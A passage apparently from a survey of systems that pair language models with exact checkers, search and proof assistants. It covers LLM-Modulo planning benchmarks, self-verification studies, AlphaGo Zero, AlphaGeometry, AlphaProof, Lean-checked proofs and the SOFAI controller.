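The program rejected 53% of the sentences, and all 50 stories needed at least one replacement. On 200 questions about where an object was, GPT-3 alone got 29% right. The same set-up got 100% right when GPT-3 translated the story and the program answered, though in that case the program worked as a solver rather than a checker.

A second task used family stories from the CLUTRR dataset. BART, a smaller language model trained on such stories, proposed sentences, and the solver Z3 rejected contradictions, such as someone being married to their own sibling. When people saw a rejected sentence beside its replacement, they preferred the replacement 84% of the time if the story's opening came from the dataset and 79% if the system had written it. Nye and colleagues also tried replacing Z3 with a neural network trained to detect contradictions,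 but people preferred its choices only 51% and 58% of the time, which is not clearly better than chance. But Z3 had an advantage, because the researchers had given it the rules of family relationships.

In a third task, a network had to follow instructions such as "walk to the big square" on a grid. It predicted both the moves and the target square, and a program accepted only moves that ended on that square. With 5,000 training examples, this check raised accuracy on ordinary test cases from 57.2% to 74.7%. Accuracy stayed at zero on a test of an adverb that had appeared only once in training. An adverb changes how the agent moves, and the program checked only where it ended up.

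### The LLM-Modulo loop

The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati made the general case for this division of work. Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues (2024), in *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks*, argued that language models can neither plan nor check plans by themselves, but that they know a little about almost everything and are good at suggesting ideas. Their proposed system, LLM-Modulo, surrounds a language model with checkers, which they call critics:

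1. The model reads the problem and proposes a complete plan.
2. The model rewrites the plan in whatever format each critic needs.
3. The critics test different aspects of it. Hard critics apply exact rules, such as a budget. Soft critics judge matters of style and may be language models themselves.
4. If all the hard critics accept the plan, the system can return it. Otherwise, a controller combines the criticisms into a new prompt.
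5. The model proposes another plan, and the loop repeats until it succeeds or reaches a limit.

In Blocksworld, a standard test in planning research, a hand moves blocks one at a time. Each action has preconditions, which must be true before the action can happen.

| Action | Preconditions |
|---|---|
| Pick up X | X is on the table, nothing is on X, the hand is empty |
| Put down X | The hand holds X |
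| Unstack X from Y | X is on Y, nothing is on X, the hand is empty |
| Stack X on Y | The hand holds X, nothing is on Y |

Suppose that block C sits on block A, block B stands alone on the table, and the goal is to have A on B. The exchange between model and checker might go like this:

- The model proposes: pick up A, stack A on B. The checker rejects the first action because C is on A.
- The model proposes: unstack C from A, pick up A, stack A on B. The first action now works, but it leaves C in the hand. The checker rejects the second action because the hand isn't empty.
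- The model proposes: unstack C from A, put down C, pick up A, stack A on B. All the preconditions hold and A ends up on B, so the checker accepts.

The loop never returns a plan that breaks the checker's rules, but it may return no plan. Kambhampati and colleagues report that up to 15 rounds of feedback raised success to 82% on Blocksworld and 70% on a delivery problem called Logistics. On a version of Blocksworld with disguised names, success reached only about 10%, because the model rarely proposed anything close to a valid plan.

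### How planning scores have changed

The disguised version comes from the benchmark *PlanBench* (Valmeekam, 2022). Earlier tests mostly used common-sense tasks, for which a model might recall a suitable plan instead of working one out. PlanBench's best-known set has 600 Blocksworld problems with three to five blocks. Mystery Blocksworld presents the same problems with misleading words, so putting down a block becomes "succumb" and holding one becomes "pain". The change makes no difference to a planner, a program that searches for a valid plan by exact rules.

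*LLMs Still Can't Plan; Can LRMs?* (Valmeekam, Stechly and Kambhampati, 2024) compared ordinary language models with o1-preview, an early version of OpenAI's first reasoning model. None of the models in this table was given a worked example.

| | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 35.5% | 0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 0% |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 62.6% | 0.8% |
| o1-preview | 97.8% | 52.8% |
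| Fast Downward (planner) | 100% | 100% |

The reasoning model was a great improvement, but it did much worse when the problems changed. Its score fell to 37.3% when random strings replaced the ordinary names. On 110 larger problems with ordinary names, each needing at least 20 steps, it scored 23.6%. Given 100 problems with impossible goals, it recognised 27 as impossible and produced a full but useless plan for 54.

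Some later models have nearly solved Mystery Blocksworld. *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) reports a score of 97% for Gemini 3 Flash without any outside program, but only 33% for GPT-5.4. GPT-5.4 scored below o1-preview, which suggests that it did little or no reasoning before it answered. Another language model, GPT-5-mini, marked the plans against reference answers, so these figures are less certain than those from an exact checker.

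In *Frontier Large Language Models Rival State-of-the-Art Planners*, Corrêa, Pereira and Seipp (2025) set a much harder test. They generated 360 new problems in eight domains, including Blocksworld problems with up to 477 blocks, and checked every plan with VAL, a standard exact program. The models had no tools, and each planner had 30 minutes per problem.

| Problems solved, out of 360 | Ordinary names | Random names |
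|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 20 | 0 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 157 | 93 |
| GPT-5 | 205 | 152 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 245 | 231 |
| Scorpion Maidu (planner) | 234 | 234 |

Scorpion Maidu won a track of the 2023 International Planning Competition, so the original gap between language models and planners has closed on this measure. The gap between results with ordinary names and with random names has almost closed too. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 14 fewer problems when the names were random. Its written reasoning showed that it could recognise four of the eight domains from their structure alone, and memory may have helped it there. But it solved seven fewer problems in those four domains and seven fewer in the four it never recognised, so memory is unlikely to explain most of its success.

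The remaining gap varies by domain. On Rovers, a domain about exploration vehicles, Gemini solved 16 of 45 problems and the planner Scorpion Maidu solved 31. Scorpion Maidu also runs on a single processor core, while the language models need large clusters of specialised chips.

Language models also fail less predictably. In *Analysis of Optimality of Large Language Models on Planning Problems*, Bohnet, Mozer and colleagues (2026) gave Gemini 3 Pro Blocksworld problems with more and more blocks to put in place. Two planners, limited to 60 seconds, could not get beyond about 25 blocks, while Gemini still found the shortest possible plan for some problems with more than 100. When the researchers disguised the problems as abstract graphs, Gemini began to fail occasionally at about 90 and failed consistently after 150. Between those sizes, success on one problem is weak evidence of success on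 the next, so checking each plan remains useful even for a model that plans well.

Kambhampati's claim that language models can't plan therefore no longer holds for reasoning models. His case for checking their plans depends instead on whether a model could check them itself.

### Can a model check its own plans?

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, compared several ways of using GPT-4 on four tasks. In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, the player colours the points of a network so that no two linked points share a colour. The table shows how many of 100 problems GPT-4 solved. Self-criticism and the checkers that gave feedback could each run for up to 15 rounds.

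| | Game of 24 | Graph colouring | Blocksworld | Mystery Blocksworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One attempt | 5 | 16 | 40 | 4 |
| Most common of 15 answers | 6 | 14 | 42 | 4 |
| Self-criticism | 3 | 2 | 55 | 0 |
| Exact checker, no feedback, 15 tries | 28 | 40 | 68 | 9 |
| Exact checker, no feedback, 25 tries | 42 | 44 | 72 | 14 |
| Exact checker, "wrong" as feedback | 36 | 38 | 60 | 10 |
| Exact checker, first error as feedback | 38 | 37 | 87 | 8 |

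Self-criticism made GPT-4 worse on three of the four tasks. In a separate test, GPT-4 rejected 113 of 118 correct colourings. A system with such a checker rejects correct answers and keeps trying until it runs out of rounds.

The best evidence that a model can instead check its own plans comes from Google DeepMind. *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique* (Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues, 2025) reports that up to ten rounds of self-criticism raised Gemini 1.5 Pro's score on PlanBench's Blocksworld problems from 49.8% to 89.3%. With an exact checker in the same loop, the score was 91.5%, a difference within the margin of error. Each self-criticism was a majority vote of five, and without voting the score was 85.5%.

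Most of the improvement came from the instructions to the critic. The prompt listed the rules and told the model to take each action in turn, look up its preconditions, test them, and write down the resulting state. With these instructions, Gemini's accuracy on 1,000 problems with three to seven blocks rose from about 56% to 79.5%. Accuracy reached 64.0% when the prompt left out the rules and the step-by-step procedure, and only 57.5% when it also omitted the request to check every action.

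The successful critic thus followed the same procedure as VAL, but without VAL's exactness. Its typical mistake was to accept a bad plan. Because of this, self-criticism without voting scored 79.5% on a test set with three to seven blocks, against 92.7% with the exact checker. On Mystery Blocksworld, self-criticism with voting and exact checking both ended at about 38%, because the difficulty was in proposing a valid plan and a better checker did not help with that.

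These experiments used models from before the rise of reasoning models, and whether self-criticism helps still depends on the set-up. *Testing the Planning Claims of LLM-Based Agents against Formal Semantics* (2026) also used older models, including Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite. Its agents had to carry out plans in a simulation where one impossible action ended the attempt, and adding a critic didn't improve on a standard agent. A survey, *Complex Problem Solving in Large Language Models* (2026), lists results from arithmetic, common sense, planning and programming. Self-correction had mixed and often negative effects, while outside or stronger feedback improved on the baseline in every case listed.

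Outside checking has also helped reasoning models. In *Planning in Strawberry Fields*, Valmeekam, Stechly and colleagues (2024) put o1-preview in a loop with exact checkers for up to ten rounds.

| o1-preview | Alone | With checker | Cost alone | Cost with checker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blocksworld, 20 or more steps | 24% | 98% | $52 | $139 |
| Graph colouring, 20 points | 64% | 94% | $27 | $56 |
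| Sokoban (pushing boxes) | 13% | 44% | $43 | $203 |
| Trip planning, 10 cities | 4% | 16% | $131 | $535 |

When *Towards Reliable and Robust LLM Planning* (2026) added exact feedback on a Blocksworld test, GPT-4o's score rose from 55% to 69.5%, and DeepSeek R1, which had less room to improve, went from 94% to 100%. Neither study gave the reasoning model the same number of extra rounds to check its own work step by step, so they show that exact checking still helps, but not how much better it is than careful self-criticism by the same model.

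### Exact feedback or more attempts?

A loop with a checker gives the model both more attempts and better information, and either could explain the gain. Stechly and colleagues tested these effects separately on Blocksworld. GPT-4 solved 40 problems with one attempt at each. With fifteen attempts and no checker, and the most common answer taken as final, it solved 42. With fifteen attempts and an exact checker that picked out any valid plan, it solved 68. The extra attempts therefore helped very little without a way to identify the valid plans.

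Feedback about the error raised the Blocksworld score to 87, a gain far larger than chance would produce with 100 problems. But on the other three tasks, naming the first error worked no better than saying "wrong", and repeating the original prompt 25 times did at least as well as either. The gain from exact feedback therefore comes mostly from the verdict rather than the explanation of the error.

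The Blocksworld figures also suggest that an explanation helps when a model keeps making similar mistakes. If every attempt had an independent 40% chance of success, GPT-4 would have solved nearly every problem within 15 attempts. It solved only 68, so it must have repeated similar mistakes on many problems. Naming the broken precondition gives the model information it can use to try something different.

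In *Soteria* (2026), GPT-5.4-mini wrote plans for airline customer service, and a formal verifier checked them against the company's policies, with up to eight retries. When the model could use a library of smaller plans that had already passed, 48.5% of its plans passed on the first attempt and 95.6% within the retry limit, compared with 23.3% and 63% when it wrote each plan from scratch. The failures that remained with the library were mostly syntax errors, which the model could fix from an error message, while those that persisted without it needed a new design.

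### Someone has to supply the rules

An exact checker needs a formal model of the task that lists the starting situation, the goal, and the possible actions with their preconditions and effects. If the Blocksworld rules had not required the hand to be empty before picking up a block, the checker would have accepted the second plan in the example, in which the hand picks up A while holding C.

PlanBench comes with its rules already written, but Nye and colleagues wrote theirs by hand. They regard having to write rules by hand as the main limit of their method, which suits tasks with a few critical constraints but not tasks such as writing poetry. In LLM-Modulo, an expert writes the model of each domain once, with suggestions from a language model, and the user helps to complete the description of each problem. People take no part in the exchange of proposals and criticisms, partly because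 a person who keeps prompting the language model may unintentionally steer it to the answer.

La Malfa and colleagues went further and had language models write the whole formal description, which a planner then solved. With this system, GPT-5.4 scored 100% on Mystery Blocksworld. On a set of everyday scheduling problems from Google, it did about as well with the system as without it. It scored 85% with the system and 83% without it on arranging meetings in a calendar, 81% and 85% on planning a day of meetings in different places, and 3% and 5% on planning trips. The researchers suggest that the models had already mastered these tasks, but that can't explain the result on trips, which GPT-5.4 had not mastered. Gemini 3 Flash scored 98% on trips without the system.

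A complete formal model may also make the language model unnecessary. The planner Fast Downward solved all 600 PlanBench problems in a fraction of a second each. Kambhampati and colleagues accept that a planner is far more efficient where one can be used. Their method makes most sense when people can write separate checks but no planner can handle the whole problem. They give the example of travel planning, where checks can cover the budget and the variety of attractions. Adding checks raised the success rate to about six times that of earlier methods, the best of which reached 0.7% with GPT-3.5 Turbo. On the same benchmark, checks raised o1-preview's success rate from 10% to 65%.

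Checking proposals can't establish that a goal is impossible. A planner can sometimes prove that no plan exists, but a loop of proposals and rejections stops when it reaches its limit, so the user can't tell an impossible problem from a hard one. The language model has to identify impossible goals itself, and the models that Miro-Lopez-Feliu and colleagues tested did so in under 10% of their attempts at unsolvable tasks.

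## Games and mathematics: learned intuition joined to search and proof checking

In a loop such as LLM-Modulo, an exact program rejects bad plans, but the language model's weights stay the same. Earlier, in 2017, researchers working on board games trained a fast network on the results of a slow search, then used the improved network to guide the next search. Later systems used the same idea to prove theorems.

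### Learning from one's own search

Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, took their method directly from dual-process theory. A good player's intuition picks out the few moves worth analysing, and years of analysis improve the intuition. Their algorithm, Expert Iteration, copies this with a neural network, the apprentice, and a search program, the expert:

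1. The apprentice plays against itself to produce a large set of positions.
2. The expert searches ahead from each position to find a good move.
3. Training adjusts the apprentice to imitate the expert's choices.
4. The new apprentice guides the expert's searches, which makes the expert stronger, and the cycle repeats.

They tested it on Hex, a game in which one player tries to connect the north and south edges of a board and the other tries to connect east and west. The expert uses Monte Carlo tree search, which plays thousands of simulated games from the current position, explores the moves that turn out well more often, and finally plays the move it has explored most. In simplified form, each simulation follows the move with the highest score:

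score = wins / visits + exploration bonus + 100 × p / (visits + 1)

The exploration bonus favours moves that the search has rarely tried, and p is the probability that the apprentice network gives the move. If p is 0.5, the last term is 25 after one visit, far more than the win rate, which can't exceed 1. After 5,000 visits, the term is only 0.01. The search therefore starts with the network's intuition and gradually relies more on the results of the simulated games, so it can correct the network's initial mistakes.

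The search and the network each made the other stronger. After training on about 400,000 moves chosen by the plain search, the network won 87 of 162 games against it without looking ahead. When Anthony and colleagues used the network to guide the search, the combination won 97% of its games against the plain search. Using the network doubled the search time, but doubling the plain search's simulations raised its win rate only to 56%, so the extra time explains little of the gain.

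The final system also beat MoHex 1.0, a former champion program that used a hand-made theorem prover to rule out bad moves. It won 75% of games when both programs ran 10,000 simulations per move and 59% when MoHex ran ten times as many. These games used a small 9 × 9 board, and newer versions of MoHex were stronger.

### AlphaGo Zero with and without search

DeepMind independently developed the same method for the much harder game of Go. AlphaGo Zero, which Google DeepMind (2017) announced in October 2017, started from random play and learned only from games against itself. Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, in *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge*, describe a single network that takes a board position and gives two outputs, a probability p for every move and a value v that estimates who will win. A tree search uses both outputs and produces improved move probabilities, π.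 When the game ends, its result z is 1 for a win and −1 for a loss. Training then reduces this quantity, along with a small penalty on large weights:

loss = (z − v)² − Σ π log p

The first term trains the network to predict winners, and the second trains it to immediately choose the moves that the search took longer to find.

Silver and colleagues compared the finished program with earlier ones on the Elo scale, where a player rated 200 points higher wins about three games in four. Each program had five seconds per move, except the version without search.

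| Program | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| AlphaGo Zero, network only | 3,055 |
| AlphaGo Fan (beat the European champion in 2015) | 3,144 |
| AlphaGo Lee (beat Lee Sedol in 2016) | 3,739 |
| AlphaGo Master | 4,858 |
| AlphaGo Zero with search | 5,185 |

Without search, the network was nearly as strong as the 2015 program, which used search. Adding search to the network raised its rating by 2,130 points. By the usual Elo formula, a player that far behind would win about one game in 200,000.

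This is some of the clearest evidence that a slow process can add a great deal to a fast one, because the network's weights were the same in both tests. AlphaGo Zero's search is an ordinary program that runs the fast network repeatedly, so the result doesn't show that the slow process needs a second network. The program follows the rules of Go exactly, but it relies on the network to estimate who is ahead, and those estimates can be wrong. Unlike a sound solver's answer, the chosen move is therefore not guaranteed to be correct.

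Earlier versions of AlphaGo used one network to suggest moves and another to evaluate positions. DeepMind compared this design with a single network that did both jobs, training both designs on the same games. The combined network was slightly worse at predicting moves but better at predicting winners, and the program that used it was about 600 Elo points stronger, partly because one network takes less computation than two. Suggesting moves and evaluating positions are both part of the fast process, so the result supports sharing weights within that process but doesn't show whether the search should be separate.

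### Chess from a single look

The gap between 3,055 and 5,185 doesn't prove that search is indispensable, because the network had learned to work alongside a search. In *Amortized Planning with Large-Scale Transformers*, Ruoss, Delétang and colleagues (2024) asked how well a network could play chess without looking beyond its next move. They took positions from 10 million human games and had Stockfish 16, a leading search program, estimate the chance of winning after every legal move. The resulting 15 billion estimates would have taken one copy of Stockfish about 24 years. They then trained a transformer with 270 million weights to predict these estimates. To play, it scores each legal move and picks the best.

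On the website Lichess, this network reached a rating of 2,895 in fast games against people. Memory can't explain much of that, since nearly every game soon reaches a position that nobody has played before. Ruoss and colleagues call this rating grandmaster level, but Miłosz, Duch and Grabowski (2026), in *Beyond Search-Imitation*, think the evidence is too weak for that label, because online ratings are well above those from ordinary tournaments and no such network has played at slow time controls.

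The network did worse in a tournament against other programs. AlphaZero is DeepMind's later program for chess and other games, and Leela Chess Zero is an open project built on the same ideas.

| Program | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | 1,992 | 2,470 |
| Leela Chess Zero | 2,418 | 2,858 |
| Ruoss and colleagues' network | 2,299 | – |
| Stockfish 16, 50 milliseconds per legal move | – | 2,711 |

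Search added between 400 and 500 rating points to both programs that could play with or without it. The new network rated about 400 points below the Stockfish setting it had learned from, but it solved 95.4% of a set of chess puzzles, almost the same share as AlphaZero with search.

Without looking ahead, the network struggled to finish won games. Training had labelled every position with a forced checkmate as a 100% chance of winning, whether the mate took three moves or thirty, so the network did not learn to favour the shorter route. It could switch from one winning plan to another between moves until it made a mistake. To address this, the researchers brought back search. If the network scored its top five moves above 99% and Stockfish's evaluation agreed, they used Stockfish to choose among those moves.

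Puzzle scores can also be a poor guide to playing strength. Miłosz and colleagues took a newer Leela network and trained it further on games it played against itself without search. Its puzzle accuracy rose from 93.9% to 94.9%, while its playing strength stayed about the same or rose slightly. A version trained only on puzzles improved most on puzzles but lost roughly 260 rating points in games. When the original network failed a puzzle, the winning move was its second choice 71% of the time, so even a brief search comparing its top two moves might have corrected many of the failures.

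These networks resemble the language models that learned with practice to answer without writing out their steps. The networks' training data came from slow reasoning, which the strongest chess engines still use. *How Reasoning Evolves from Post-Training Data*, a study of language models that play chess, gives April 2026 ratings of 3,652 for Stockfish and 3,444 for Leela, both of which use search.

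*Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models* compares two ways of adding search to a language model. In the first, a tree search outside the model queries it about moves and positions. In the second, the model is trained to write out a search tree as text. This second method produces a chain of thought structured as a search, and it needs no component besides the model.

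### AlphaGeometry adds the missing point

A game program can list every legal move, but a proof may need an object that isn't in the problem statement. For example, a program that only draws conclusions from the given facts can get stuck trying to prove that a triangle ABC with AB = AC has equal angles at B and C. Adding D, the midpoint of BC, creates triangles ABD and ACD, which have three pairs of equal sides. They are therefore congruent, so the angles at B and C are equal.

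AlphaGeometry, a DeepMind system described in *Solving olympiad geometry without human demonstrations* (Trinh, Wu and colleagues, 2024), pairs a language model with a deduction engine. The engine applies fixed rules of geometry, and algebra on angles, ratios and distances, until it proves the goal or can derive nothing new. If it gets stuck, the language model suggests a new point to add to the diagram, and the engine tries again. A bad suggestion wastes time but can't produce a false proof, because every deduction comes from the engine.

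The language model learned from problems that the engine had generated. The researchers drew nearly a billion random sets of starting facts, had the engine derive what it could from each, and traced each conclusion back to the facts it needed. Some proofs used points that weren't needed to state the conclusion. In one example, the engine proved that the line HA is perpendicular to BC by using two other points, D and E, which a person given only H, A, B and C would have had to think of. The model first trained on all 100 million proofs, then trained further on the roughly 9 million that contained such points.

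Trinh and colleagues tested the parts on 30 geometry problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), a yearly contest for school students.

| System | Problems solved, out of 30 |
|---|---|
| GPT-4 writing proofs by itself | 0 |
| Deduction rules | 7 |
| Deduction rules and algebra (the full engine) | 14 |
| Full engine, points suggested by GPT-4 | 15 |
| Full engine, points suggested by human-designed rules | 18 |
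| AlphaGeometry | 25 |
| AlphaGeometry without the first stage of training | 21 |
| AlphaGeometry without the extra practice on added points | 23 |

Both components mattered. The trained language model added 11 problems to what the engine could solve alone. The version with human-designed rules had 250 parallel processes and an hour and a half per problem, to match AlphaGeometry's computation, so extra attempts don't explain AlphaGeometry's seven-problem lead over it. GPT-4's suggestions added only one problem, which shows that a general model from 2023 was a poor substitute for one trained for this task, but is weak evidence about the models of 2026.

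### The older method was better than it looked

Trinh and colleagues had also tested Wu's method, which dates from the 1970s and uses no learning. It gives every point coordinates and turns each geometrical condition into an equation. For example, the line from (x₁, y₁) to (x₂, y₂) is perpendicular to the line from (x₃, y₃) to (x₄, y₄) if:

(x₂ − x₁)(x₄ − x₃) + (y₂ − y₁)(y₄ − y₃) = 0

The method then uses algebra to check whether the equation for the conclusion follows from the others. In principle it can settle all 30 problems, but the algebra can become too large for any computer to handle. Trinh and colleagues reported that one existing program using the method solved 10 with a 48-hour limit.

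Sinha, Prabhu and colleagues (2024), in *Wu's Method can Boost Symbolic AI to Rival Silver Medalists*, retried Wu's method with different software and solved 15 problems, although they couldn't enter four of the others. An ordinary laptop solved 14 of the 15 in less than five seconds each. Wu's method and AlphaGeometry's deduction engine together solved 21 problems without a neural network. Wu's method also solved two problems that the full AlphaGeometry system had failed, so those two systems together solved 27, while the average gold medallist would have solved about 26.

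The learned component's advantage over exact methods therefore shrinks from seven problems to four. It may be even smaller, because Sinha and colleagues did not combine Wu's method with human-designed rules for adding points. *Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Geometry Solving with Efficient Heuristic Auxiliary Constructions* (2025) reports gold-medal-level results from such rules. A symbolic method can score low because of how it was implemented, as with the logic solvers that improved when someone wrote a better prompt.

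The 30 problems were also a selection, because AlphaGeometry's formal language couldn't express every question. Chervonyi, Trinh and colleagues (2025) report in *Gold-medalist Performance in Solving Olympiad Geometry with AlphaGeometry2* that it solved 54% of all IMO geometry problems since 2000. They gave the second version an engine with fewer rules that ran about a hundred times faster. The Decoder, a technology news site, highlighted the finding that the new language models could write complete proofs as well as suggest points, which hinted that the engine might one day be unnecessary.

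### AlphaProof and the 2024 olympiad

Most olympiad problems are not geometry, and no fixed list of deduction rules covers them. For these, DeepMind built AlphaProof around Lean, a formal language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. A person or program writes a proof by issuing commands called tactics, such as "split this goal into two cases", and Lean reports what remains to be proved. The tactics build a complete record of the argument, and a component of Lean called the kernel checks that it is a valid proof of the statement.

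AlphaProof treats theorem proving as a one-player game. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes how its network, with 3 billion weights, was trained to suggest tactics and estimate how many more steps a proof would need. A tree search explores the suggestions, as in AlphaGo Zero, and the network learns from the attempts that succeed. Unlike Go, which always starts from an empty board, theorem proving requires many different problems for practice, so a language model translated about a million problems into 80 million Lean statements. Many were unfaithful to the originals, but this did no harm in training because AlphaProof could still try to prove or disprove them as written.

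The network needed less search as it trained. The final version solved about 30% of past IMO problems with only 300 simulated steps, while earlier versions solved fewer even with far more steps. Extra computation still helped. The table shows results on past IMO problems other than geometry, with computation measured on one of Google's TPU chips.

| Computation per problem | Problems solved |
|---|---|
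| 2 minutes of search | 33.2% |
| 12 hours of search | 43.7% |
| 50 days, including practice on similar problems | 53.9% |
| 500 days, including practice on similar problems | 58.3% |

The last two rows describe another kind of slow process. The system generates easier, related versions of a hard problem, trains on them, and then tries the original again with its updated weights.

At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems and AlphaGeometry 2 solved the geometry problem. Together they scored 28 points out of 42, one below the threshold for a gold medal. AlphaProof took two to three days for each solution, while contestants have nine hours for all six problems. Experts had translated the five non-geometry problems into Lean by hand.

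A general language model, Gemini 1.5 Pro, had a small part in this. Some problems ask for an answer, such as all the functions that satisfy an equation, as well as a proof. For these, Gemini, which could run Python programs, produced hundreds of candidate answers. AlphaProof quickly disproved most of the wrong ones and concentrated on the remaining candidates.

### From silver medals to perfect scores

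A year later, general reasoning systems outperformed this arrangement. Google DeepMind and OpenAI each scored 35 points at the 2025 IMO, as Chen (2026) reports in *RedNote’s AI model is first to achieve flawless score at maths Olympiad*. Both companies' systems read the problems and wrote their proofs in ordinary language, so nobody had to translate anything into Lean.

In July 2026, two Chinese systems, one from Huawei and one from RedNote's maker Xiaohongshu, scored all 42 points on the International Mathematical Olympiad, according to ABC Color's *IA alcanza puntaje perfecto en Olimpiada Internacional de Matemáticas* (2026). News reports disagree about which did so first.

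| Year | System | Score out of 42 |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | AlphaProof and AlphaGeometry 2 | 28 |
| 2025 | Google DeepMind and OpenAI, in ordinary language | 35 each |
| 2026 | Huawei and Xiaohongshu | 42 each |

The 2025 results show that a system can reach gold-medal level without a formal prover or a geometry engine, though such components may still be useful. The rise from 28 to 35 doesn't measure the effect of removing them, because the problems change every year and the language models had also improved greatly.

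The perfect scores came from two different kinds of system. Xiaohongshu entered dots-note-3.0, a large language model. Huawei entered an agent built for the contest (Zhong, 2026, *华为小艺AI以满分42分摘得IMO 2026金牌，AI智能体首次满分攻克国际数学奥赛*). The agent turned problems into formal statements, reviewed its intermediate results, and called programs for algebra and for drawing diagrams. Because both systems got the maximum score, we can no longer tell from the contest whether the extra tools help.

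Lean guaranteed that AlphaProof's solutions were correct. When systems went back to writing proofs in ordinary language, someone had to read the proofs to check them. This is little work for an olympiad proof, which is only a few pages long and solves a problem to which expert graders already know several solutions. It is much more work for a new proof of hundreds of pages.

### Research mathematics in 2026

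In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the seven Millennium Prize problems. The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids flow, and the question is whether a smooth flow can "blow up", reaching infinite speed in a finite time. OpenAI's proof, which a computer has checked, shows that it can when a smooth outside force acts on the fluid. Live Science reported in *Why would you ruin your career?* (2026) that about 10,000 AI agents found the proof in 88 hours.

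The same month, Anthropic published the first complete computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. Andrew Wiles had proved the theorem in the 1990s, so the task was to write out the whole argument in a form that a computer could verify. Dozens of AI agents did this in 11 days under the direction of one researcher, according to Anthropic's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026).

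General models did both the guessing and the reasoning in these projects, and only the proof checker remained a separate component. Lean does contain some small solvers, such as a tactic for linear arithmetic that Hubert and colleagues made available to AlphaProof, and an agent that writes Lean can use them for routine steps. But deciding what to prove next, which AlphaProof did with tree search, no longer needed a specialised program.

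The proof checker was worth keeping because errors accumulate over a long proof, and the checker catches every invalid step. The agents can therefore make many mistakes, which waste time but don't end up in the final proof. Many agents can also share the work, because any agent can use a lemma the checker has accepted without depending on another agent's unchecked reasoning.

### What a checked proof guarantees

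If the kernel accepts a proof, the formal statement follows from Lean's axioms, no matter who wrote the proof. Nobody has to understand the argument to rely on it. The guarantee depends on the kernel having no relevant bug, which is a much smaller assumption than trusting thousands of pages of reasoning by a neural network.

A writer can cheat in Lean by using "sorry", a placeholder for part of a proof to be filled in later, or by adding new axioms. A program can easily detect both. AlphaProof's training environment rejected any step that used "sorry", then sent each finished proof to the kernel.

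It is harder to make sure that the formal statement means what people think it means. Here are four attempts to state Fermat's Last Theorem:

| Formal statement | What a proof would establish |
|---|---|
| aⁿ + bⁿ ≠ cⁿ for all positive whole a, b, c and all n > 2 | Fermat's Last Theorem |
| The same, but a, b and c may be zero | Nothing, as it is false: 0³ + 1³ = 1³ |
| The same as the first, but only for n = 4 | A far easier theorem, which Fermat proved himself |
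| The same as the first, but for all n that are both above 2 and below 2 | Nothing of interest, because no such n exists |

Only the second mistake would show up on its own, because every attempt at a proof would fail. The kernel would accept correct proofs of the third and fourth statements as readily as a proof of the real theorem. Logic solvers have the same translation problem, and even a perfect checker doesn't remove it. Definitions can cause similar errors. In Lean, subtracting natural numbers gives 0 when the result would be negative, so 3 − 5 is 0. A formula copied from a textbook can therefore change its meaning without any error message.

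People can check the statement of Fermat's Last Theorem in a minute because it uses only whole numbers and powers. The hundreds of intermediate definitions in the proof need less care, since a faulty one could only have made the proof fail or take a strange route. For Navier–Stokes, the statement itself depends on definitions of a smooth flow, an outside force and a solution, so an expert has to compare each one with the original problem.

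The official description of the prize problem allows a smooth outside force, so a proof that uses one answers the question. Many people would still want to know whether a fluid can blow up without one. In November 2026, the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge released a heavily AI-assisted proof that it can, which Terence Tao discussed in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity...* (2026). Both proofs have versions that a computer can check, but they prove different theorems, and people had to determine which question each one answers.

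People also have to decide who deserves credit. Buckmaster says that OpenAI took up its method after hearing about his unpublished work with Alpöge, who works at Anthropic. Live Science reports that OpenAI denies having seen that work and says Buckmaster's prompts to its coding tool could not have influenced its model. The computer check can't settle this dispute, because a proof's validity doesn't depend on where its ideas came from.

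## Working systems: deciding when the slow part takes over

Lean checks every step of a proof, however long that takes. Most working systems have to use their slow part more sparingly, because a user is waiting, each call costs money, or a robot must react quickly. One solution is a controller that decides case by case whether to call the slow part, as the GPT-5 router did. In a cascade, which is simpler, the fast model hands over any case where its confidence falls below a threshold. Other systems run both parts all the time, and the fast part acts on the slow part's latest conclusions.

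All of these can save time without preventing any mistakes. Only a comparison with the slow part working alone can show whether a combined system is more reliable as well as quicker.

### SOFAI's controller

SOFAI, short for Slow and Fast AI, follows Kahneman's account, in which a fast process proposes an answer and a slow one may step in. Bergamaschi Ganapini, Campbell and colleagues, including Francesca Rossi of IBM, outlined an early version in *Thinking Fast and Slow in AI* (2021) and later tested it on a navigation task in *Fast, slow, and metacognitive thinking in AI* (2025).

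In this task an agent crosses a grid to a goal whose position it doesn't know. It loses 4 points for every move and 50 for breaking a constraint (by entering a forbidden cell, for example), and gains 10 for reaching the goal. The fast solver uses records of earlier journeys to pick the move that has scored best from the current cell. The slow solver weighs two estimates of each move's value, one for the real grid and one for a grid without constraints.

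The fast solver always proposes a move first. The controller then decides what to do with it:

1. It sets its trust in the fast solver to the lower of two numbers, the solver's confidence in this move and the share of its past moves that broke no constraint.
2. If trust is above a risk level chosen in advance, and the journey is going about as well as usual, the controller accepts the move.
3. Otherwise it works out the cost of the slow solver, which is the time the solver is likely to need divided by the time left. A cost above 1 means there isn't enough time, so the controller accepts the fast move.
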